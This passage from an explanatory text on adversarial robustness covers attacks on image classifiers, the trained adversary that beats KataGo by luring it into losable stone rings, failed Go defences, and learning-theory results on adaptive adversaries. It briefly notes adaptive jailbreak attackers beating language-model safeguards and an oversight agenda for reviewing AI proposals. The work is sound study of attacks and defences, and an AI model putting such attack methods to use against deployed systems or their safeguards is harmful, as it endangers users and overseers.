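| Standard training | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of the leaderboard | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Top of the leaderboard | CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 steps | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Average of 30 adversarially trained networks | ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 steps | 73.12% | 46.69% |

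The standard network misclassifies about 5% of ordinary images and every image after the attack. Adversarial training helps a great deal, but the best network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still fails on about 26% of images after an attack that most people would barely see. That network dates from 2024, and its designers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images.

That 26% is an average over images drawn at random. An attacker who can also choose the starting image can raise the error rate further, and the factor-B bound applies again. The vulnerable images have probability 0.26, so B = 4 is enough to make the network fail every time.

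The accuracies on altered images are also upper limits, because a better attack might find alterations that AutoAttack misses. A method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it at the top for CIFAR-10, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attackers reused alterations that worked on a related network.

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboards. The adversarially trained networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than standard networks of exactly the same design, where published accuracies for those were available. The compared networks also differ in training data and other details, so these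 gaps do not perfectly isolate the effect of the training method. The top CIFAR-10 entry is only about one point less accurate than the standard network in the table, but it is far larger, and the best standard networks reach 99.5%.

Whether the extra errors on unaltered images are acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. With the CIFAR-10 figures in the table, the 2018 network makes fewer errors overall than the standard one only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. For the top entry, the threshold is about 1.5%. Standard training is still the best choice for a designer who expects almost no attacks and considers all errors equally bad.

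### An adversary trained against KataGo

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI doubted that more capable systems would avoid these failures without special effort. It gave only a 20% chance that anyone would solve the problem before transformative AI arrived. Some of its researchers had helped test whether greater capability brings robustness, using the board game Go, which programs play far better than any human.

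In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, meaning it played against itself and trained on the results. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead from the current position. Search is measured in visits per move, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

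The adversary could only play legal moves. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

- The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Ordinary self-play would have taught it to play good Go, but here it learned whatever worked against this opponent.
- When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
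- It started from random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, Wang and colleagues moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first successful adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

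Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack also works on the unpatched KataGo. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games.

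More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties.

Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo by taking the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. The adversary itself did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo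 without further training.

### Three attempts to defend Go programs

After Wang and colleagues published the attack, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others could withstand an adversary that could train again.

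Go seemed a promising setting for a defence. Go programs play far better than people, an attacker has only a limited number of legal moves, and a program doesn't have to play badly against weak opponents to play well against strong ones. People can also easily learn to spot the cyclic attack.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. They trained the transformer from scratch by self-play until it played at the level of top humans.

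| Defended program | Kind of attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick that does not use a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Cyclic, by the last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
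| After nine rounds of the arms race | Cyclic, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against a newly trained adversary. The last adversary of the arms race used only 26% of the computing power that went into the program it attacked, and the separately trained one used less than 5%. The new cyclic attacks differ from the original in details a human player would hardly notice, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it.

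The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games against the KataGo produced by the arms race, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo. Both programs in the arms race also beat nearly all earlier versions of their opponent, so the training was not cycling through the same strategies. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. The bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

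These results also show that a test using only old attacks can overstate robustness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games that the cyclic adversary had already played, this reduced the attack's estimated success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The network was better at recognising rings, but they did not train a new adversary against it. The patched KataGo had done even better against the old adversary before a new one beat it. Fixed tests also overstate the robustness of language models' safeguards. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attackers who adapt to the model succeed far more often than a fixed set of attempts.

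### How far self-play resembles ERM

KataGo's weakness looks much like that of the model that fails in a rare environment, although KataGo did not learn by ERM on a fixed data set. Its network learned from positions in games KataGo played against itself, so it could misjudge positions that rarely came up in those games without raising the training loss much.

In a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, a commenter whom Tseng and colleagues identify as KataGo's developer suggested how this could have happened. A network might learn to judge whether a group of stones is safe by a simple local rule that counts the empty points next to it. The commenter guessed that such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so the network would gain little in training from learning the more complicated correct rule. If the guess is right, a B of only about 1,000 lets an adversary produce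 the exceptions in every game, which it can do by steering play towards rings.

According to the comment, the weakness came from a combination of scarce data and the convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a vision transformer, which has no convolutional network, so the scarcity of such positions in self-play is the more likely cause. They do not rule out that a much larger transformer would behave differently.

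Self-play differs from ERM in other respects. ERM trains on a fixed distribution, whereas in self-play each improvement to the model changes the opponent and so changes the positions in the next games. The opponent also plays to win, so if KataGo has a weakness that it can find itself, self-play will exploit it and then train it away. I.i.d. sampling does not target weaknesses in this way. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but the proofs assume a much more thorough search for the best reply than is feasible in real training.

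An opponent that works in the same way as the learner tends to share its blind spots. Self-play can also go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who keeps adapting to the last opponent never settles on a strategy. *GARIP* (2026) tests a remedy that pulls the learner towards a running average of its past play. To measure how exploitable an agent is, it freezes the agent and trains a new opponent against it. The remedy helped in Connect Four and Othello, but in a small game where self-play does not cycle, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit. KataGo's weakness to rings does not look like cycling, because later versions seem never to have learned to handle rings, rather than learning and then forgetting.

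Training against a varied population of opponents may help with both problems. In experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained this way were harder to exploit than agents trained against a fixed opponent. Nobody has yet shown that this approach would make a superhuman Go program safe from an adversary like the one that beat KataGo.

### Minimising the worst-case training loss instead

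If low average loss gives so little protection, the designer could choose the model with the lowest worst-case loss on the training data. How much this helps again depends on what the adversary can do.

Minimising the worst-case training loss may change nothing if the adversary reweights individual cases. With the 0-or-1 loss, a model's worst-case error is min(1, Bε), which never falls as ε rises. The model with the fewest training errors, which ERM already chooses, therefore also has the lowest worst-case training error. The two methods can differ when losses take values between 0 and 1, or when the adversary has to reweight whole environments. In the earlier example, when the rare environment appeared once in training, minimising the worst training loss would pick model A instead of B. But in the 90% of samples where the rare environment is missing, the worst training loss contains no information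 about it.

Against an adversary who alters cases, the natural method is robust ERM, which picks the model with the lowest average of worst-case losses over the training examples:

(1/n) · Σ max over x′ in U(xᵢ) of ℓ(f, (x′, yᵢ)).

Adversarial training of image classifiers is an approximate version of this. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that even an exact version can fail. They constructed a class of VC dimension 1, for which ordinary ERM works well on i.i.d. data. They also constructed an adversary against which no learner that picks a model from the class can guarantee low robust risk, however much data it has, even though some model in the class has zero robust risk.

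Spam filtering can illustrate the construction. Suppose there are 300 spam templates, and a spammer can change each one into many variants, with no variant belonging to two templates. Each model in the class has exactly 100 weak templates. It misses one variant of each, which no other model misses, and labels everything else as spam, including all 300 unaltered templates. The class contains one such model for every possible choice of 100 weak templates.

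This class has VC dimension 1. To label two messages in every possible way, it would need a model that misses both and another that misses only one. But at most one model misses any given variant, so if a model misses both messages, no other model misses either of them.

Now suppose the spammer uses only 200 of the templates, chosen at random, and uses them equally often. The class contains a perfect model, the one whose 100 weak templates are those the spammer never uses. The company trains on 100 messages, so it sees at most 100 of the templates.

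1. Robust ERM finds a model with a worst-case training loss of zero by making sure that none of its weak templates is among those in the sample.
2. At least 200 templates are missing from the sample. The spammer never uses 100 of them and does use the rest, but the sample doesn't show which are which.
3. The model must have 100 weak templates somewhere. However the learner picks them, on average at least 50 will be templates that the spammer uses.
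4. The spammer uses 200 templates equally often and can get a variant past the filter for at least 50 of them. The robust risk is therefore at least 1/4 on average.

More data would solve this problem, since the company would eventually see all 200 templates. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine copies of the construction, one for every sample size, into a single class in which models built for one copy fail on the others. The combined class still has VC dimension 1. For any number of training examples, there is a distribution for which a learner restricted to the class has at least a 1/7 chance of a robust risk above 1/8.

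The VC dimension doesn't predict this because it depends only on how the models label fixed messages, while robust risk depends on which templates have a variant that gets through. For any number of templates, a class of VC dimension 1 can produce every possible pattern of weak and safe ones. The usual argument that training loss is close to true risk therefore doesn't apply to the worst-case loss.

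A learner that is allowed to combine models does much better. In the spam example, the company can follow the majority vote of any three different models. Since no two models miss the same variant, at least two of the three label any given variant correctly, and the robust risk is zero. The majority vote is not in the class, because every model in the class has 100 weak templates and the vote has none.

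Montasser and colleagues prove that some version of this works for every class with finite VC dimension and every adversary of this kind. When some model in the class has zero robust risk, their learner proceeds as follows.

1. It takes many small subsets of the training examples and runs robust ERM on each, which gives a pool of models.
2. It lists the permitted alterations of all the training examples. There may be infinitely many, but it can treat two alterations with the same correct label as one if every model in the pool labels them in the same way, which leaves a finite list.
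3. It assigns weights to the items on the list and picks a model from the pool whose weighted error is below 1/3. The ordinary guarantee for finite VC dimension ensures that one exists, whatever the weights.
4. It raises the weights of the items that this model got wrong and repeats the previous step. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen models are right about each item, so their majority vote labels every permitted alteration of every training example correctly.

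The vote also works on new examples because the subsets that produced its models contain only a few of the training examples. The remaining examples then serve almost as a held-out test, with a correction for the number of ways to choose the subsets. Robust ERM has to find a single model that is right about all the alterations, whereas the vote only needs most of its models to be right about each one, so different models can be wrong about different alterations.

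The theorem does not give a practical training method. The number of examples it requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, although it grows much more slowly for flat boundaries. Listing the permitted alterations could take far too long for images, and the designer has to know which alterations the adversary can make. The impossibility result also does not mean that robust ERM fails for every class. On CIFAR-10, robust ERM has raised accuracy under attack from zero to over 70%, though Montasser and colleagues point out that adversarial error is often much higher on test images than on training images, as one would expect if the worst-case loss is harder to estimate from a sample.

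Even the majority vote needs the original examples to be independent draws from D, both in training and in use. The adversary can alter each message after it arrives but cannot choose which message comes next.

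## What happens when the adversary responds after every prediction?

Suppose the spammer chooses every message, and the company retrains its filter after each one. Learning theorists model this as an online game that lasts T rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary presents a case, such as a message.
2. The learner predicts its label.
3. The adversary reveals the correct label.
4. The learner updates its model.

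The adversary may know the learner's algorithm and everything that has happened so far. The learner aims to keep its cumulative regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The obvious way to use ERM in this game is to start each round with the model that has the lowest total loss so far. Researchers call this follow-the-leader.

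### The threshold adversary

Suppose every message has a score between 0 and 1, and each filter in the class flags messages with scores above some threshold. Like the link-counting filters, this class has VC dimension 1.

The adversary keeps track of which thresholds agree with all the labels so far. In each round it presents a message whose score is the midpoint of that interval, and gives it the label that the learner did not predict. The first four rounds might go like this:

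| Round | Score | Prediction | Correct label | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Spam | Legitimate | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Legitimate | Spam | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Legitimate | Spam | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Spam | Legitimate | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

The learner has been wrong four times, although a threshold of 0.6 gets all four messages right. The interval halves in each round but never disappears. After T rounds the learner has made T errors and some threshold has made none, so the cumulative regret is T, the highest possible. The adversary can do this to every deterministic learner, including follow-the-leader with any fixed rule for breaking ties.

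A learner can randomise its predictions to make them harder to foresee. But the adversary can then toss a fair coin for each label and move to the matching half of the interval. Each prediction has a 1/2 chance of being wrong, so the learner makes T/2 errors on average, and some threshold still fits every label. This adversary ignores the predictions, so it could toss all its coins and write out the messages in advance. Rakhlin and colleagues prove more generally that, against a learner that plays as well as possible, an oblivious adversary can force as much expected regret as an adaptive one. The coin-toss sequence is hard because each message depends on the labels of the earlier ones.

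The same class is easy to learn when the data are i.i.d. and some threshold classifies every message correctly. In round t, follow-the-leader picks a threshold between the highest legitimate score and the lowest spam score among earlier messages. It can misclassify the new message only if that message's score falls in this gap, which would make it the highest-scoring legitimate message or the lowest-scoring spam message among the first t messages. Because the data are i.i.d., each of these t messages is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of an error is at most 2/t. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of errors is at most about 14.

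This argument requires only that the messages arrive in random order. If someone shuffled the adversary's 1,000 messages before showing them to the learner, follow-the-leader would make at most about 14 errors on average. The adversary causes 1,000 errors by always sending a message from inside the gap.

### How much precision the adversary needs

The adversary needs about 2ᵀ different thresholds to force T errors. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives the exact number of errors for a finite set of c thresholds. The best deterministic learner makes log₂ c errors in the worst case, rounded down, which is 9 for 1,000 thresholds. The best randomised learner makes about half as many on average.

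A learner can achieve this by predicting whichever label most of the remaining thresholds give. Each error rules out at least half of them. This halving method works for any finite class F that contains a perfect model, and makes at most log₂|F| errors.

Follow-the-leader has no such protection. Suppose the scores and thresholds are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the learner breaks ties by choosing the highest threshold that fits the past. The adversary first sends a message with a score of 1,000. The filter passes it, but the correct label is "spam", which rules out only the threshold of 1,000. The learner then chooses 999, so the adversary sends a score of 999, and this continues until the filter has made 999 errors.

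Real filters store numbers with limited precision. If scores have 64 bits, the halving method makes at most 64 errors, so the infinite class overstates the danger for a single threshold. The bound is much less reassuring for large models. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits, so the bound allows 16 billion errors.

### The Littlestone dimension

We can draw the threshold adversary's plan as a tree. The message with score 0.5 is at the top. One branch, for the label "spam", leads to the message with score 0.25, and the other, for "legitimate", leads to the message with score 0.75. Each of those messages has two branches in turn. A path from the top to the bottom is one possible run of the game.

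A class shatters such a tree if, for every path, some model in the class agrees with all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree the class shatters, counting only trees whose paths all have the same length. If the class shatters such trees of every depth, the dimension is infinite, as it is for thresholds on [0, 1].

The Littlestone dimension would equal the VC dimension if every branch had to use the same message at each level. Because branches can use different messages, the Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension and can be far larger. For example, threshold filters cannot give two fixed messages all four combinations of labels, but the adversary picks the second message after it knows the first label, so it can choose one for which both labels are still possible.

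If the class has Littlestone dimension d, an adversary can force d errors on any deterministic learner by starting at the top of the tree and always taking the branch that the learner did not predict. When the class contains a perfect model, some learner also makes at most d errors. For each message, this learner groups the models that fit the past by whether they label the message "spam" or "legitimate", and predicts the label whose group has the higher dimension. If the models that fit the past have dimension k, the two groups can't both have dimension k, because joining their trees under the current message would give a tree of depth k + 1. Each error therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining models by at least one, so the learner makes at most d errors.

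When no model is perfect, the learner can only aim for low regret. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that the lowest expected regret a learner can guarantee is of order √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension and T is the number of rounds. Earlier upper and lower bounds had differed by a factor of √(log T). The average regret per round is then of order √(d/T), which goes to zero as T grows. If d is infinite, no learner can guarantee that average regret goes to zero. The Littlestone dimension therefore determines what is learnable in the online game, as the VC dimension does for i.i.d. data.

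Filters that draw a flat boundary through numerical features also have infinite Littlestone dimension, because with a single feature they include the thresholds. So one of the most common kinds of classifier is learnable from i.i.d. data but not against an unrestricted adversary. (Some limits on the adversary, and strongly convex losses, which have at least a fixed amount of curvature, can rescue follow-the-leader.)

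Even with a dimension of 1, a learner can make avoidable errors if it has to pick a model from the class, as ERM does. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a class of n models, each of which flags a different single message. The adversary sends only legitimate messages, so a learner that can predict anything makes no errors if it always answers "legitimate". But a learner restricted to the class must always use a model that flags some message.

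With 1,000 rounds and 145 models, a learner that picks a model uniformly at random every time errs with probability 1/145 in each round, or about 7 times in total on average. If it instead discards models that have been wrong, the adversary can send 144 different messages in turn, with chances of error of 1/145, 1/144 and so on up to 1/2. The expected number of errors is then about 4.6. In general, the adversary can force an expected loss that grows with the logarithm of T. In the spam-template example, too, a combination of models succeeded where a single model from the class could fail.

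A learner designed for the worst adversary can also make more errors than a simpler one when there is no adversary. Daga and Ramu studied filters that flag messages whose scores fall between two cut-offs, with 1,023 possible scores. Their worst-case optimal learner makes at most 18 errors. A simpler learner, which waits for the first message that it should have flagged and then searches for each cut-off separately, can make 19. But when the cut-offs and the order of the messages were random, the optimal learner averaged 9.0 errors and the simpler one 6.8.

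### A random sample can misrepresent the stream

A company might retrain on a random sample of its messages instead of all of them. Suppose it keeps each message with probability 10%, whatever the content. If the spammer had fixed all the messages in advance, the sample would very probably look like the whole stream.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe an attack by an adversary who can see which messages the company keeps.

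1. The adversary sends a message with a score of 0.5.
2. If the company keeps it, the adversary restricts itself to scores from 0.5 to 1. Otherwise, it restricts itself to scores from 0 to 0.5.
3. It sends the midpoint of the new range and repeats the process.

Each new message then scores higher than every message in the sample and lower than every message the company discarded. After 1,000 rounds, the sample consists of the about 100 lowest-scoring messages in the stream.

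This is enough for ERM to fail. Suppose all 1,000 messages are legitimate, and let s be the highest score in the sample. A filter with threshold s makes no errors on the sample but flags the other 900 messages. It has the same training error as a filter with a threshold of 1, which makes no errors on any of the 1,000 messages.

A large enough random sample still gives a good estimate of the share of the stream made up by any one group of messages that we specify in advance, such as those with scores below 0.3. This is because the adversary has to send each message before the company makes the random draw for it. The attack works by creating a group, the messages with scores up to s, that depends on the results of the draws.

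If there are only finitely many groups to worry about, a union bound covers all of them. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that a random sample of fixed size k estimates the shares of all |R| groups to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

k ≥ 2·(ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

This is four times the number of examples in the i.i.d. formula for a finite class. With 64-bit scores, a sample of about 38,000 messages is enough to estimate the share below every possible threshold to within 5 percentage points, with 95% probability. That holds however long the stream is and whatever the adversary does.

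The attack needs much finer scores, because halving the range 1,000 times takes about 300 decimal digits. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (Dogariu and Yu, 2023) presents a version that needs fewer. Since the company discards 90% of messages, the adversary can place each one nine-tenths of the way up the range, so that the range usually shrinks by only a tenth. This version needs about 140 digits, still far more than computers normally store for a number.

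For infinite collections of groups, Alon and colleagues proved an adversarial law of large numbers. A fixed sample size is enough for streams of any length if and only if the collection has finite Littlestone dimension d. The size needed is at most of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The i.i.d. version has the same form, with the VC dimension in place of d.

Here the messages depend on the sample, so it does not help to count the ways the class can label a fixed set of messages, as the usual i.i.d. proof does. Alon and colleagues instead start by counting rules that go through the stream one message at a time and decide whether each belongs to the group. For a collection of dimension d, roughly nᵈ such rules are enough to reproduce every group on every possible stream of n messages. A union bound over these rules gives almost the right sample size, and a finer argument removes the remaining logarithmic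 factor.

A stream can depend on the sample without anyone intending harm. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of people who query a database and choose their next question based on the last answer. These users are unlikely to produce the worst possible sequence, but the i.i.d. guarantee no longer applies.

### A failure that Hedge repairs

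Follow-the-leader can also fail with only two models. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with 1,000 rounds. In the first round, model A has a loss of 0.5 and model B a loss of 0. After that, the losses alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

After round 1, B is ahead, so follow-the-leader picks B and loses 1 in round 2. The totals are now 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so follow-the-leader switches to A and loses 1 in round 3. It keeps switching and losing 1 in every round until the end. Its total loss is about 999, compared with 499.5 for A and 500 for B, so its regret is about 500.

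The threshold class defeats every learner, but here the fault lies with follow-the-leader, which stakes everything on a lead of half a point. The Hedge algorithm spreads its bets. In each round it picks option k with a probability proportional to

exp(−η·Lₖ),

where Lₖ is the option's total loss so far and η is a positive number called the learning rate. A large η makes Hedge behave like follow-the-leader, and a small η keeps the probabilities close to equal.

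If losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are K options, Hedge's expected cumulative regret is at most ln K/η + ηT/8, whatever the adversary does. The proof tracks W, the average of exp(−η·Lₖ) over the K options, which starts at 1.

1. At the end, W is at least exp(−η·L\*)/K, where L\* is the total loss of the best option, because that option alone contributes this much.
2. Each round multiplies W by the average of exp(−η·loss) over Hedge's own random choice of option. By the same fact about variables confined to an interval of length 1 that gave Hoeffding's inequality, this average is at most exp(−ηh + η²/8), where h is Hedge's expected loss in that round.
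3. After T rounds, W is therefore at most exp(−ηH + Tη²/8), where H is Hedge's total expected loss.
4. Combining steps 1 and 3 and taking logarithms gives H − L\* ≤ ln K/η + ηT/8.

Step 2 averages over Hedge's random choices, which the learner controls, and not over the data. The proof therefore holds however the losses are generated, as long as the adversary sets each round's losses before it sees which option Hedge has drawn.

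The bound is smallest when η = √(8·ln K/T), where it equals √(T·ln K/2). With two options and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.075 and the bound is about 19. On the alternating sequence, Hedge gives the current leader a probability of only 0.509, so it loses about 509 in total and its regret is about 10.

The bound grows slowly with the number of options. For the company's 1,000 filters and 10,000 messages, it is 186 errors, or about 1.9 per 100 messages. No learner can do much better in general, because the filters that guess at random force a regret of about √(T·ln K/2).

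This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. A learner that doesn't know T can instead lower η over time. Seldin gives a version whose expected regret is at most √(T·ln K) for every T, which is about 26 in the two-option example.

Follow-the-leader sometimes does better than Hedge. De Rooij and colleagues also tested a second, nearly identical sequence, with losses of (1, 0) in each of the first two rounds and alternating losses after that. Option B then stays ahead, and follow-the-leader's regret is only 0.5, while the regret of Hedge with a fixed learning rate keeps growing. Follow-the-leader's regret is at most the number of times the lead changes. With i.i.d. losses and a single best option, the lead changes only finitely often, which is why ERM does so well there. De Rooij and colleagues designed FlipFlop, an algorithm that switches between the two approaches. Its regret is at most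 5.64 times follow-the-leader's regret, plus 4.64, and it also has a worst-case bound of the same order as Hedge's.

### Low regret still allows a disastrous error

Cumulative regret compares the learner with the best fixed model on the messages that actually arrived. If the company had used that model throughout, an adaptive spammer would have sent different messages. Zero regret therefore doesn't show that the company did as well as it could have against that spammer.

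Regret is also a total over all rounds, so we can infer little from it about the worst single round. In the first round, Hedge picks each of two filters with probability 1/2. If one of them is about to make a disastrous error, Hedge has a 50% chance of making it too, and its regret bound still holds.

Giving disasters a larger loss doesn't solve this. Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and a disaster has a loss of a million. The bound applies only to losses between 0 and 1, so we have to divide every loss by a million and then multiply the bound by a million. For two options and 1,000 rounds, the bound becomes about 18.6 million, which allows 18 disasters.

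*Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this gap among its open problems. Training a system online, on the cases that arise in use, reduces the shift between training and deployment. But AISI notes that this gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors could still occur. That matters most in what AISI calls high-stakes settings, where one error could cause large-scale harm. Some proposed training methods have a similar limit, because they guarantee a property such as honesty in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases, and an adversary who can choose the cases will look for the remaining fraction ε.

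AISI asks whether developers could apply something like online training to a system's proposed actions before it carries them out. The learner would then make the errors it needs to make in proposals that somebody can still reject. AISI also asks whether a system could abstain when unsure while keeping its regret bounded and letting its overseers learn as much as possible.

Suppose the learner with 1,000 thresholds abstains whenever the thresholds that fit the past disagree, and sees the correct label afterwards. If one of the thresholds is perfect, this learner never makes an error, but the adversary can make it abstain 999 times by sending messages that each rule out only one threshold. The halving method would have made at most 9 errors. If none of the thresholds is perfect, the learner can be wrong even when all the remaining ones agree.

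## When does empirical risk minimisation still work against an adversary?

The midpoint adversary can force an error in every round because it can send a message with exactly the score it wants. An adversary with worse aim does much less damage. Suppose that in each round the adversary picks a probability distribution p, and chance then draws the message from p. The distribution is σ-smooth if, for every event A,

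p(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ,

where μ is a fixed base distribution and σ lies between 0 and 1. A smooth adversary can therefore raise the probability of any event by at most a factor of 1/σ, which is the B of the factor-B bound. With σ = 1, it has to use μ in every round, so the messages are i.i.d. As σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. The adversary can still look at everything that has happened so far and choose a new distribution each time.

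### Why poor aim defeats the midpoint attack

In the earlier threshold-filter example, suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the base distribution is uniform, σ = 0.05, and some threshold classifies every message correctly. In each round, the learner uses the midpoint of the interval of thresholds that fit all past messages, so every error at least halves the interval.

After 15 errors, the interval is at most 1/32,768 wide. The learner can only be wrong about messages that score inside it, and the adversary can give those a probability of at most 20/32,768, or 0.06%. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner therefore makes at most about 0.6 further errors on average. In total, this adversary can cause about 16 errors on average, whereas the unrestricted one can cause 1,000.

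*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) proves a similar result for every class with finite VC dimension d, even if no model is perfect and the adversary chooses the labels. Up to a lower-order term, the best achievable regret grows like √(dT·ln(T/σ)). So VC dimension determines what is learnable, as it does for i.i.d. data.

The proof compares the adversary's messages with a larger pool of independent ones. In each round, it draws k candidate messages from μ and accepts each candidate z with probability σ·p(z)/μ(z), which smoothness keeps at or below 1. An accepted candidate has exactly the distribution p, so the first one can serve as the adversary's message. Each candidate has a probability σ of being accepted, so all k are rejected with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.05 and 230 candidates per round, there is a better than 99% chance that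 every one of 1,000 rounds has an accepted candidate. In that case, all the adversary's messages come from a pool of 230,000 independent draws. If few messages in the pool fall into some small region, few of the adversary's messages can fall there either, however it adapts.

The learner can use this by running Hedge on a finite list of models. The list is chosen so that every model in the class agrees with one on the list except on inputs that have tiny probability under μ. Its length can be exponential in the VC dimension, and writing it down requires knowing μ. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the list with calls to an ERM program, but its learners still need samples from μ, and their regret grows much faster as σ shrinks.

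Smoothness is a reasonable assumption when something outside the adversary's control adds noise. If somebody holds a doctored sign in front of a camera, the angle and the light will alter the image the camera records. But a spammer's text arrives exactly as written, so σ is close to zero if the spammer keeps resending one message.

### Plain ERM against a smooth adversary

The designer usually doesn't know μ, but can run ERM without it. *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (Block, Rakhlin and Shetty, 2024) analyses a learner that, in each round, uses the ERM model fitted to all past data. The result has three conditions.

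- The messages are σ-smooth.
- The loss is the squared difference between prediction and label.
- The class contains a correct model f\*, meaning that the average label of a message x is f\*(x), whatever happened before. The adversary chooses the messages but not what their labels should be.

They measure the total error, which is the sum over all rounds of the squared difference between ERM's prediction and that of f\*. If the labels are 0 or 1 and f\* is always right, this is just the number of mistakes. Up to logarithmic factors, they bound its expected value by √(dT)/σ. The average error per round therefore goes to zero for every class with finite VC dimension, including the thresholds that an unrestricted adversary makes unlearnable. (A later version of the analysis improves the bound to √(dT/σ).)

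With i.i.d. data, the total error would grow only like log T. Block and colleagues give an example in which a drifting adversary makes it grow faster. In their example, all messages are legitimate, and ERM breaks ties by choosing the lowest threshold that fits the past messages, so it wrongly flags any message that scores higher than all earlier ones.

1. The adversary draws scores uniformly from a window of width σ, which starts at the bottom of the range.
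2. After every mistake, it moves the window up by a small step s.
3. The top of the window then always contains a strip at least s wide that no earlier message could have reached, so each message has at least an s/σ chance of causing a mistake.
4. The window reaches the top of the range after about (1 − σ)/s mistakes.

A large step causes mistakes quickly but soon runs out of room. The best step size gives at least ½·√(T(1 − σ)/σ) expected mistakes. For σ = 0.05, this bound compares as follows with the earlier one for follow-the-leader on i.i.d. data:

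| Rounds | Mistakes with i.i.d. data | Mistakes against the drifting adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at most 14 | at least 69 |
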